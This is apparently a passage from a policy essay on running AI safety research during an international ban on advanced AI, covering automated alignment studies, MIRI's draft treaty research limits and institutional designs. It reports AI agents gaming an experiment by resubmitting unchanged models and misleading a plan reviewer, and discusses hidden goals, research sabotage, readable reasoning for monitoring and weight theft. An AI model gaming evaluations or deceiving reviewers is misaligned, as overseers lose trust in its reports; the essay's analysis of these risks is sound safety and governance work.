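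On each test, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test would have closed half of the gap to a perfect score. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed. That mean is zero if the model fails to improve on any one test, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving the model on only one.

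The agents reduced all ten faults. For each fault, the model treated with their best method also did better than the untreated model on another test that no agent had seen. The treated models nearly always did better under Petri, an automated audit that uses simulated conversations to provoke bad behaviour.

The agents' win over human researchers is less impressive than it sounds. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. But the people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which inflates it because some attempts score well by luck. Chen and colleagues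 do not treat this as a direct comparison.

They also started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. For work of this kind, a ban that kept current models available would leave the project with plenty of cheap labour.

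The researchers flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent, for cheating. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight, an agent had tried to mislead the program that reviewed the agents' plans. The reported results include none of the flagged methods. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so we can infer little from the low figure about agents that would.

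*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on problems without a score to improve. The problems were the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas of language models and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was designed for. Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 worth of model use and time on graphics chips for each question. People who had written the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

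The human experts rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did the engineering well. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But they lacked judgement. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that their drafts were inadequate, often for the reasons the human experts later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Each finished with more than half of its budget for model use unspent.

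A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways. The sample is still tiny. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, and the result could soon be out of date because AI has improved so quickly.

Both studies used Opus 4.8 at about the same time, so the different outcomes probably come more from the tasks than from the model. Chen's agents had a number to raise and could try many times, while the agents in the other study had to decide what would count as an answer. A safety project needs both kinds of work, but the decision to end a ban would depend mainly on the second, because no benchmark measures whether a superintelligence would stay under control.

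Neither study shows whether AI can align a superintelligence. The first dealt with faults that people already know how to measure, in models too weak to be dangerous. The second shows what agents could not do in mid-2026.

### When the agents' work looks right but is wrong

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss three ways a safety project that relies on AI agents to do research could fail. The agents could secretly sabotage the research, nobody could find a solution and everyone would know it, or the research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. They are most concerned about the last, which could happen even if every agent were honest, because many important alignment tasks have no clear standard of success and are hard to supervise.

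An unnoticed mistake in the safety research would be worse for an exit plan than an obvious failure, since governments might lift the ban because of it. The experts in the study by Kirgis and colleagues easily saw what was wrong with the agents' work. But the danger grows as agents' papers become good enough that experts can't find the flaws quickly, so better agents may make the project's results harder to trust for a time.

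Scher and colleagues' worry that AI able to solve the hard problems would already be dangerous applies here too. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, AI systems that took over the safety research would at a minimum have to be able to automate both AI development and the technical safety work that follows. If that work includes conceptual research that is hard to check and that AI is comparatively bad at, systems good enough to take over the research could already speed up AI development enormously. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the people behind the scenario agreed that AI might not become philosophically competent enough by default and that making it so might be very difficult. They wished they had thought about this more carefully.

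More AI labour also does not always bring proportionally faster progress. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that two factories can make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that make the same discovery have produced little more than one team would. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks. Experiments also have steps that must follow one another. Running more copies of a slow AI would not shorten the sequential work that Soares describes, but a faster AI could shorten some of it. If it could do the thinking at all, and thought ten times as fast as a person, it would finish 25 years of pure thought in two and a half years.

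### How well findings carry over to stronger models

Evidence on whether safety methods carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones is thin, and it points in both directions.

Chen and colleagues applied the agents' best methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had worked on, and the improvements held for all ten faults. This is encouraging, although the larger models were still small by current standards. When agents tried to improve their score on only one test, their results did not generalise, so a project should judge its methods on many different tests from the start.

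An experiment at Anthropic earlier in 2026 went less well. Researchers there were trying to improve how a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. They measure how much of the performance gap a method closes, from zero, where the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, to one, where it reaches its full ability. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, two researchers who spent seven days improving existing methods reached 0.23. AI agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. Both models were small, though, with four billion parameters in the strong one and half a billion in the teacher. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production. One disappointing attempt doesn't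 show that such methods never transfer, but a safety project would have to make a similar transfer every time it moved from a laboratory model to a system that people use.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by working on the stronger model directly. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit of all ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released version.

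This is the closest thing so far to one generation of AI aligning the next, but there are reasons for caution. The two models were close in ability. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Anthropic also acknowledges in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* that it did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. That omission matters a great deal for a ban, because developers will train their systems much further once the ban ends.

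A safety project could learn more about transfer without training a more capable model, because developers have already built models at many levels of ability. Researchers could develop a method on an old model, write down how well they expect it to work on each later one, and then test it on those models. After doing this for many methods, they would know roughly how quickly a method weakens as the gap in ability grows. They should keep the strongest models out of the early work so that they can use them for a fair final test.

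Any prediction about systems stronger than the best existing model would still be an extrapolation. Controlled advances like those in Plan A would add points to the curve, but developers would have to build the stronger systems before anyone knew whether the curve extended to them.

### Signs that a project is on course

Any well-funded project will produce more papers and higher scores on familiar benchmarks, so both are weak evidence of progress. Correct predictions about models that researchers had not yet examined would be more informative. Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to forecast which new failures will appear in the next generation of models, using only knowledge of the previous generation. Researchers can check its forecasts against past generations, whose failures are already known. If the forecasts became accurate, including for rare failures, governments would have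 some reason to believe a forecast about a system that nobody had built. A long list of repaired faults would offer little reassurance if the forecasts kept missing important failures.

Another test is whether researchers can detect hidden goals. One team could train a set of models and give some of them a hidden goal, such as weakening the security of the code they write. A second team would then try to identify those models and their goals. It should find nearly all of them with few false alarms, even when the first team trains the models to resist inspection. Once the models have been repaired, other researchers could retrain them heavily on unrelated tasks and check whether the unwanted behaviour returns.

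The project should also test the people and AI systems that check its research. Its managers could insert known errors into alignment papers and count how many the reviewers catch, since Bowkis and colleagues worry about undetected mistakes. The catch rate would need to stay high as the agents' papers became more sophisticated. Evaluations like those Kirgis and colleagues ran, but with unpublished alignment questions, would show whether agents had become useful for more than engineering.

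Theoretical progress is harder to recognise from outside, and a project could spend ten years on a framework that turns out to be wrong. One reasonable sign of progress would be researchers developing a concept on one family of models and then using it to correctly predict the behaviour of a quite different family. Another would be early critics of the concept starting to use it in their own work.

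These measurements could also help determine what limits the field's progress. If the project doubles its staff and results come no faster, time or theory is probably the constraint, and the ban will have to be long. If methods keep failing on the strongest existing models in ways that tests on weaker ones did not predict, the case for controlled advances becomes stronger, but the advances also become more dangerous. If none of the measures has improved after several years of good funding, governments should put more money into slower routes such as human enhancement and plan for a ban that lasts decades.

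## Separating banned research from permitted research

A safety project has to retrain models, invent new methods and publish its findings. Developers do the same things to make AI more capable, so a ban on capabilities research can easily restrict safety projects too. The simplest ban would avoid this problem by limiting only the size of training runs, but MIRI's researchers think it would soon fail.

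### Why some proposals restrict research

A model's capability depends on the compute, algorithms and data used to train it. If someone finds an algorithm that reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, a training run within the legal limit can produce a model that previously required a run above it.

Scher and colleagues worry first about steady progress in algorithms. If the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, as it has historically, a rule that exempts clusters of up to 16 H100 chips would have to cover single chips after about two and a half years.

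Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Another such jump could come with little warning. Researchers might also succeed with an approach very different from today's neural networks and need so little compute that no limit on training would apply to them.

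### How quickly better algorithms erode a training cap

A rough calculation, which is not MIRI's, shows what is at stake. Suppose a ban caps training at 10^24 FLOP and leaves research free. The largest published estimate for a training run in late 2025 was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the cap. If the same compute becomes *r* times as effective each year, a legal run will match that one after:

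years = log 500 / log *r*

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a legal run catches up | Basis for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | About 24 | A guess at what would remain under a research ban |
| 3 times | 5.7 | The historical estimate that Scher and colleagues cite |
| 6 times | 3.5 | Illustration |
| 16 times | 2.2 | Illustration |
| 60 times | 1.5 | A MIRI analysis from December 2025 |

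The factor of three comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues, and it may be too low. MIRI's researchers say in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that newer data appear to show a much faster trend. A month later, MIRI published a far higher, though tentative, estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Catch-up progress, the kind that matters here, means matching an existing capability with less compute.

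The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, that savings work equally well in small and large runs, and that nobody lowers the cap. If some savings appear only in very large runs, legal models will catch up more slowly. If the largest runs are now ten times bigger than in late 2025, the gap will take about two years longer to close at a factor of three per year. The table shows when the cap stops holding AI below the level of the best models of 2025. That could be well before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, since matching those models would not produce superintelligence.

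The table also suggests that slowing research matters more than setting a very low cap. If progress continues at a factor of three a year, cutting the cap to a tenth of its size would gain about two years, while slowing progress to a factor of 1.3 a year would gain eighteen.

### What MIRI's draft restricts

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement restricts research as well as training runs, which it caps at 10^24 FLOP.

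MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and finding out afterwards might be too late. It therefore proposes capping training compute at 10^24 FLOP, well below what frontier models use, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. MIRI compares this to braking hard when driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It admits that governments would be betting that nobody could train a superintelligence under the cap with the algorithms available when the agreement began, and those algorithms keep improving while governments negotiate.

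The limit for retraining existing models is lower, at 10^23 FLOP, because governments can't stop people from using models that are already public, but they can try to prevent large modifications. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them.

Owners would have to keep any cluster above the 16-chip limit in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Sixteen chips would need about two years to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP using the fast, low-precision arithmetic that MIRI assumes. Smaller groups of chips could stay where they are, as long as nobody networks them into a larger cluster.

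Article VIII covers research. It restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that would significantly move general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the compute needed to build it
- methods for spreading training across many sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the limits on compute
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- more powerful or more efficient chip designs

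A Research Controls division would classify each restricted activity as Controlled or Banned. Researchers could continue Controlled activities under monitoring. Member states could not fund, host, teach or publish Banned research. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

This wording is narrower than that of an earlier draft, *Article VIII* on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The earlier draft restricted any improvement to frontier methods that raised capabilities or efficiency, even if the improvement was not significant. It also restricted all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. That clause could have covered work by alignment theorists who hope to find a more understandable way of building AI.

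MIRI expects the whitelist for training runs above 10^22 FLOP to contain methods from before the agreement, so inspectors who found a newer method in the training code would take it as a sign of illegal research. A team that had invented a better way to train models to be honest could look guilty for the same reason.

The agreement's technical body maintains the whitelist and can redraw the boundaries of restricted research, but the United States and China can each veto its changes. The text is slightly inconsistent about how the boundaries can be changed. Under Article VIII, the body changes them through the procedure in Article III, but Article III leaves Article VIII out of its general list of articles whose technical details the body may propose to change. Research boundaries appear there only under urgent changes. A final treaty should fix this, because safety researchers will need routine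 changes as well as emergency ones.

Neither the training article nor the research article lists alignment research as a permitted activity. The training article lets the technical body create carve-outs for "safety evaluations", as well as for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. These carve-outs could allow training above the cap under supervision. But evaluating a model means measuring its capabilities and behaviour, while much alignment research tries to change that behaviour. Alignment researchers would therefore depend on their work falling outside the four restricted categories, or on officials interpreting "safety evaluations" broadly. One of the people behind the draft has acknowledged that they did not yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII.

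### Five ways to draw the line

A drafter could separate banned research from permitted research by compute, topic, the researchers' intended outcome, a whitelist, or licensing each project. Most proposals, including MIRI's, combine several of these methods. Three kinds of safety work show where each method would go wrong.

| Basis for the line | Interpretability work that also speeds up training | A small model trained to misbehave | Theory done without computers |
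|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, even if it describes much more efficient AI |
| Topic | Depends on whether officials judge the question or the finding | Allowed unless the list forbids training harmful behaviour | Depends on how broad the list is |
| Intended outcome | Allowed if the team can prove its purpose | Doubtful, because the team wants the model to misbehave | Allowed if the theorist can prove the purpose |
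| Whitelist of training techniques | Allowed, but nobody can use the speed-up in a large run | Allowed if the team uses standard methods | Outside the list until someone tests it in a large run |
| Licence for each project | Allowed, with conditions on publishing | Allowed after a delay | Hard to justify or enforce |

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, can also speed up training. Suppose a team investigating how a model acquired a hidden goal discovers that nine-tenths of the training data taught the model almost nothing. Other developers could then train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute. At the historical rate of progress, a reduction that large takes about two years.

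A compute limit would not stop the team, because analysing a model takes little compute. Under MIRI's draft, the study would probably be legal when it began, but the finding would count as restricted research because it dramatically reduced the compute needed. The team could not have known this in advance. The draft sensibly requires every state to set up a secure channel for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. The team could report the speed-up through this channel and publish what it had learned about hidden goals.

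Small discoveries are harder to handle. A 10 per cent saving in compute is not dramatic, but ten or eleven of them together cut the compute needed by about a factor of three. If researchers published that many each year, the cap would erode at the historical rate even though no single result met the draft's test. Whoever reviews publications therefore has to track the combined savings and be able to withhold a finding that looks harmless by itself.

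**A small model trained to misbehave.** Tests for hidden goals need models deliberately trained to misbehave. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, or word fragment, that the model trains on. Training an existing model with seven billion parameters on 100 million tokens therefore takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP. This is less than a two-thousandth of the amount at which MIRI's draft requires approval, so a limit on compute would still allow such experiments.

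Larger versions of this experiment could be paused, because the draft lets the technical body pause an approved run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and here the worrisome behaviour is deliberate. A ban on training deceptive models would make the work illegal at any size, though a legislator might see such a ban as common sense. A whitelist is less of a problem because it covers only training techniques, not what the model learns.

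Licensing each project would let officials require precautions, such as keeping the model off the internet. But it would work badly for trial-and-error research. The AI agents in the study by Chen and colleagues tried 1,601 methods, and a committee could not realistically approve that many one at a time. A licence should instead cover a programme of experiments and limit the models and compute they use.

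A mathematician using only pen and paper might prove something useful about which goals an artificial mind will keep as it learns, and might also work out a much more efficient learning algorithm. A compute limit would restrict neither. A list of banned topics could ban the algorithm, but a list as broad as MIRI's earlier wording might also ban the proof.

Requiring a licence for theoretical research would mean making people get permission to think. Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *Why a research ban?*, a page on their book's website, that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. A government can restrict publication, but in the United States this raises constitutional problems. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about designing nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen. When the magazine The Progressive planned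 to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, the government went to court but later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this rule violates freedom of speech. A ban should leave theorists free to work and discuss safety, and require review only when they are about to publish a method that could make training much cheaper.

A compute limit gives safety researchers the most certainty, since they can calculate in advance whether an experiment is legal. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes such thresholds as imperfect but among the best current options for identifying models that need closer scrutiny, and recommends a mechanism for updating them. A threshold that only triggers scrutiny can be crude, because officials then examine the model itself. If the threshold instead decides what is illegal, mistakes such as banning safe research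 or permitting dangerous research do more harm.

Limits on training compute also don't cover cheap breakthroughs. MIRI estimates that a run at 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so a run at 10^22 would cost around $10,000. OpenAI's first reasoning model worked through a problem at length before answering. Within about four months of its release, university researchers had added a similar ability to an existing model for less than $5,000. Research of this kind could make AI much more capable without anyone reaching the threshold for approval.

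The most workable arrangement is probably a compute limit for everyone, a short list of banned topics, and programme-wide licences for safety researchers who need to work close to the limit or a banned topic. A whitelist of approved methods makes sense for the largest permitted runs, where a mistake would be most serious, but it needs a quick process for adding alignment methods.

### Defining the ban by its outcome

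The most natural way to write a ban is to name what it is meant to prevent. The permanent prohibition in the Sanders–Casar bill does this by defining superintelligence in terms of what a system can do.

Some lawyers object that a company's legal department would look for a way around such a definition. Before training, the company can say that it doesn't expect the model to qualify, and nobody can prove otherwise. Evidence gathered after training may come too late. The company can also avoid the word "superintelligence" and describe its project as a research assistant that happens to work in every field. These lawyers want the law to prohibit earlier steps that inspectors can measure. Nuclear controls similarly restrict uranium enrichment, so inspectors don't have to wait for a finished bomb.

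Defenders of a broader definition reply that courts routinely judge hidden states of mind. A murder conviction usually requires proof of intent, and insider trading depends partly on what the trader knew. They add that if a laboratory announced plans to make Ebola spread through the air, no serious government would let it continue just because the regulations had a gap, and that governments that really believed superintelligence could kill everyone would not let researchers evade a ban through clever drafting.

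This reply works when a company says openly what it is building, as several now do, but it is much weaker once companies have a reason to hide their aims. It also doesn't help safety researchers, who would have to persuade a court that they had trained a deceptive model for good reasons, using the same explanation a dishonest company would give.

Scher and colleagues' draft combines the two approaches. It defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition. But the draft also presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to prove that a training run exceeded the limits without authorisation. A definition by outcome can state the ban's purpose and help officials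 update the rules when developers find a way round them, but it should not be the only test of whether research is a crime.

### Slowing research without full enforcement

Algorithms are harder to control than data centres because a few people can develop them on ordinary computers. Even the best detection methods would miss some of this work, so critics conclude that a research ban is unenforceable.

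Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Why a research ban?* that a ban doesn't have to stop everyone. They think making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all corporations, leaving the police and intelligence agencies to deal with the rest. The percentage is a guess, but the reasoning is good. Most AI researchers want a salary, colleagues and a reputation, and illegal work would threaten all three. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start with funding and publication for the same reason.

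Until 1996, the United States treated encryption software as a military technology and restricted its export. The rules did not stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, but they did constrain companies that wanted to sell it there. A research ban might similarly drive large companies out of a field without ending work in it.

Even this would help to preserve a training cap, as the difference between 5.7 and 24 years shows. The greater danger is a rare breakthrough. If normal progress had slowed to a factor of 1.3 a year, another discovery as large as the transformer would bring about seven and a half years of progress at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. If 0.1 per cent of them ignored the ban, 70 would still be working. The transformer paper had only eight authors, but they had Google's money and computers, which an underground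 group would lack.

### Rules that safety researchers can rely on

The same deterrent works on safety researchers, perhaps more strongly, since people who worry about dangerous AI are unlikely to want to break a law against it. Vague rules would stop some of the research that the ban depends on. A university's lawyers might refuse a project that was probably legal, since the penalties for approving an illegal one would be severe and nobody would punish them for saying no. Meanwhile, a company determined to build more capable AI could afford better lawyers and take the risk.

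Under MIRI's draft, researchers could ask the Research Controls division whether a project was allowed. The draft sets no deadline for a reply, however, and a young researcher on a two-year contract can't wait a year for one. A ban could reduce this problem in several ways:

- It could list common kinds of alignment research that are legal below a stated amount of compute, with worked examples.
- It could treat silence as permission if officials do not answer within, say, thirty days, at least for small experiments.
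- It could protect researchers from prosecution if they stumble on a way to make training cheaper and report it promptly.
- It could require officials to publish their decisions, leaving out dangerous details, so that other researchers know where the line is.

An exemption for safety research creates a loophole, because companies can describe almost any improvement as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some ways and also a better product. The exemption should therefore depend on what researchers do and how they handle the results, regardless of what they call the project. For example, the rules could require companies using the exemption to submit efficiency gains for review and keep them out of their commercial models.

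In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares support exceptions for medical AI if it has adequate oversight and avoids "dangerous generality". Safety researchers can't meet the second condition so easily, because the systems they most need to understand are the general ones. They will need a broader exception than medical researchers do, and closer supervision in return. Yudkowsky and Soares add that better ways to verify how people use AI chips would let governments permit more activities. In alignment research, officials would have less reason to refuse an experiment if inspectors could confirm that it stayed within its licence.

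## Organising the safety project under the ban

Safety researchers who are legally allowed to work under the ban will still need salaries, computers and models to study. Someone must employ them, and someone must look after the most capable models and decide who may use those models. Governments could give these jobs to one international institute, to national projects that inspect each other, to licensed companies, or to a fund that lets independent researchers apply for compute.

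| Arrangement | Who controls the models | Who pays | How it could turn into the development it was meant to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One international institute | The institute, under a treaty | Member states | Its leaders keep approving slightly stronger models |
| National projects under inspection | Each government, with foreign inspectors on site | Each government | A government uses its project to prepare for a race |
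| Licensed companies | The companies, within limits set by regulators | Customers and investors, with subsidies | Companies present capability gains as safety work |
| Independent researchers | A host that runs the models for them | Public or charitable grants | Researchers publish cheaper training methods that others exploit |

### One institute with a monopoly

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an institute that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do.) Member states would ban training runs above a set size everywhere else. The suggested limit is 10^24 FLOP, the same figure MIRI's draft used two years later. At first, the plan would rely on cloud companies to refuse larger jobs.

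MAGIC would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, which were among the largest at the time. Its researchers would try to build equally capable systems that were provably safe, and would move slowly to stronger ones only after succeeding. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. Nobody can currently prove that a large neural network is safe, so an institute that took this rule literally might never get past its first stage.

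Member states would jointly support the institute and share the benefits, though the proposal has no formula for dividing the costs. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the early benefits to be scientific, such as new medicines discovered with specialised AI, and income from safe general-purpose systems to come later. They want as many countries as possible to join the moratorium but only a few carefully selected people to see the most advanced research.

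The institute's computers would have no internet connection, its scientists would work in separate compartments, and anyone who leaked a secret could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that such strict secrecy could slow safety research, because many groups with different ideas would probably make faster progress. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, although it would be harder to secure. They also want the institute to vet its safety results before sharing them, because a method for getting the same ability from a smaller, less opaque model could also make the largest models far more capable.

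*Taking control* (2023) also recommends MAGIC as the world's "unified AGI safety project" under a global limit on compute. Miotti later helped write *A Narrow Path*, which aims first to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then to build stable international institutions, and finally to develop a science of controllable AI. The most detailed plans of 2025 and 2026 do not include a monopoly. MIRI's draft agreement does not set up a research institute, and Plan A leaves development to many companies.

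Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the leaders of such an institute could resist pressure to approve research. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, they imagine officials who think that approving research is part of their job, or who don't want to disappoint scientists promising a cure for cancer. As evidence of such pressure, they cite two disasters from 1986. Operators at Chernobyl had attempted their safety test in 1982, 1984 and 1985 before the attempt that destroyed the reactor. NASA had delayed the space shuttle Challenger three times before its fatal launch. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that after about three delays, people go ahead because another delay would be embarrassing.

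Two disasters are not enough to establish such a limit. Earlier in the month of the Challenger disaster, NASA safely launched another shuttle after more than three delays. Yudkowsky and Soares also say they are less confident about institutions than about AI. But the pressure they describe is real, and MAGIC would add to it by promising its members medicines and income.

Supporters of an institute can reply that a company's managers face the same pressure from eager scientists, as well as pressure from shareholders and competitors. A treaty can also separate the people who want to run an experiment from the people who approve it. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests separate bodies for political decisions, scientific advice, monitoring, joint research and disputes. The head of the laboratory would then need another body's approval for a stronger model.

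A charter could go further and forbid the institute to train anything more capable than existing models. The director could then not give in to pressure for such training unless member states changed the charter first. This would address most of MIRI's worry, but it would also rule out the controlled increases in capability that supporters of Plan A think alignment research needs.

### National projects that inspect each other

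The United States and China could each run a safety project and admit the other's inspectors. Separate projects would be easier to negotiate than a joint institute because neither government would have to hand its best models to foreigners. Researchers in each project could also check the other's results, and a mistake by one project's managers would not affect all of the world's research.

A government that owns a powerful model will find other uses for it, particularly in its army and intelligence services. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes a "Plan B", a national effort that the United States might pursue without a strong international agreement. The United States would build a lead of at least a year, develop the most capable AI it could control, and then use up the lead on automated alignment research. It would also sabotage projects that refused to cooperate,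 such as Chinese ones. The plan's purpose is safety, but the Chinese government would see it as an American attempt to win the race. If inspections broke down during a ban, a national project could quickly turn into something like Plan B, since the government would already have the staff, chips and models.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends ways to make an American government project less dangerous. The project should continually assess whether it is on course to control systems more intelligent than people. It should remain able to abandon rapid development, plan for what happens afterwards, and follow strict reporting requirements so that important information reaches senior officials. Remaining able to stop is probably the hardest of these for a national project, because a government that has spent heavily and distrusts its rival will find reasons to continue.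 Foreign inspectors would help only if they could see the purpose of the experiments as well as the number of chips used.

### Licensed companies

Plan A relies on private companies, which governments would not nationalise. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* explains that companies would look for solutions to alignment in their own ways while regulators banned the most obviously dangerous practices. Relying on companies has practical advantages, since they already have the models, the computers and many of the researchers, and revenue from their customers would cover much of the cost.

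The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would let outsiders monitor AI companies. Companies would train models only in research data centres, grouped on campuses where American and Chinese auditors had monitoring devices. Other data centres would run approved models for customers. Anybody could buy computing time on the research campuses and experiment on the same models as the companies' own researchers. Nobody, including company employees, could see the model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy a model.

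A cap of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would make the weights harder to steal. At that speed, copying a 1,000-terabyte model would take about 32 years, but copying a one-terabyte model, roughly the size of some large models today, would take only 12 days. The cap would therefore protect very large future models much better than current ones. All outgoing data would also go into a public record, so a thief would have to disguise the weights as something else.

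Licensed companies would still make money from more capable products, so they would keep pressing regulators to raise the limits. Séb Krier, a critic of Plan A who used to work for the British government, has the opposite concern, that a small elite would decide which research to allow. Plan A's creators reply that regulators would ban only egregiously dangerous work and that anyone could examine the evidence behind a ban.

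Another critic points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements between governments. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while people use them. American regulators want to ban the technique, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees. A member of the AI Futures Project team replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present, and that they would welcome a better design. The comparison with the present is fair, but two governments that have given each other the power to wreck their AI industries need to know beforehand how they will handle ordinary disputes.

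### Independent researchers who apply for compute

Hausenloy and colleagues briefly mention a "compute bank", a central stock of computing power. Outside researchers could use it remotely to work on basic problems such as interpretability and alignment, while its operators monitored what they did.

Compute for this would be fairly cheap. MIRI estimates that 10^24 FLOP, the limit in its draft, would cost about a million dollars. At that price, $100 million a year would pay for 100 experiments at the limit, or 10,000 at the level where approval becomes necessary. A thousand researchers on $200,000 each would cost twice as much. The fund could allocate large amounts of compute through expert panels, as observatories allocate telescope time, and give small amounts to any qualified researcher with little review. Panels tend to prefer familiar ideas, which would be a serious weakness in a field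 that may still lack the right theory. An open market like the one in Plan A avoids panels but favours whoever has the most money, so academics would need grants to take part.

Researchers also need information. In Planned Obsolescence, an evaluator at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, describes spending months on a report about the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The evaluators had to link every question to a risk in advance, so they could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the evaluator compared the work to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. The companies could also redact what they had shared. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all of it, and when they spoke to a wider circle,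 new considerations came up at once.

Research by independent teams is the least likely to turn into a development project, because no team would control a large model. The danger is that the teams' discoveries spread. Someone still has to host the models, and a company that is itself under study has reasons to be an unhelpful host. If the ban confines research to existing models, the best combination is probably a publicly funded host with no products to sell and a large fund for independent teams. Companies could continue their own safety work under licence. A single institute makes more sense for the few experiments too dangerous to run in several places.

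### Paying a safety tax

A ban can make it feasible to accept a "safety tax", which means using safer methods even if they perform worse. For example, Plan A's supporters want models to keep reasoning in notes that people can read, although reasoning in unreadable numbers ("neuralese") might perform better.

Suppose that a neuralese model needed only a third of the compute to reach a given ability level. In a race, a company that stayed with readable reasoning would have to use three times as much compute as its rivals or fall behind them. Under a verified deal, the United States and China could both forbid neuralese. Every company would then use three times the compute for the same result, but none would lose ground to a rival, and monitors could still read the models' reasoning. The extra compute is the safety tax. It makes a useful check possible but doesn't guarantee safety, because the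 readable reasoning might leave out something important.

Inspectors would need to see how companies design and train their models, because counting chips would not reveal which kind of reasoning a model uses. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* argues that requiring companies to publish their algorithms would further discourage work on neuralese, because a company that developed it would immediately share the advantage with its competitors. If only auditors saw the work, the company might keep researching neuralese in the hope of persuading regulators that it was safe.

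The tax also requires spare compute. Under MIRI's draft, a project already training at the limit could not triple its compute, so it would have to accept a weaker model. Plan A avoids this by letting the supply of chips grow, but Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that the extra chips would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal broke down.

### How much the project should publish

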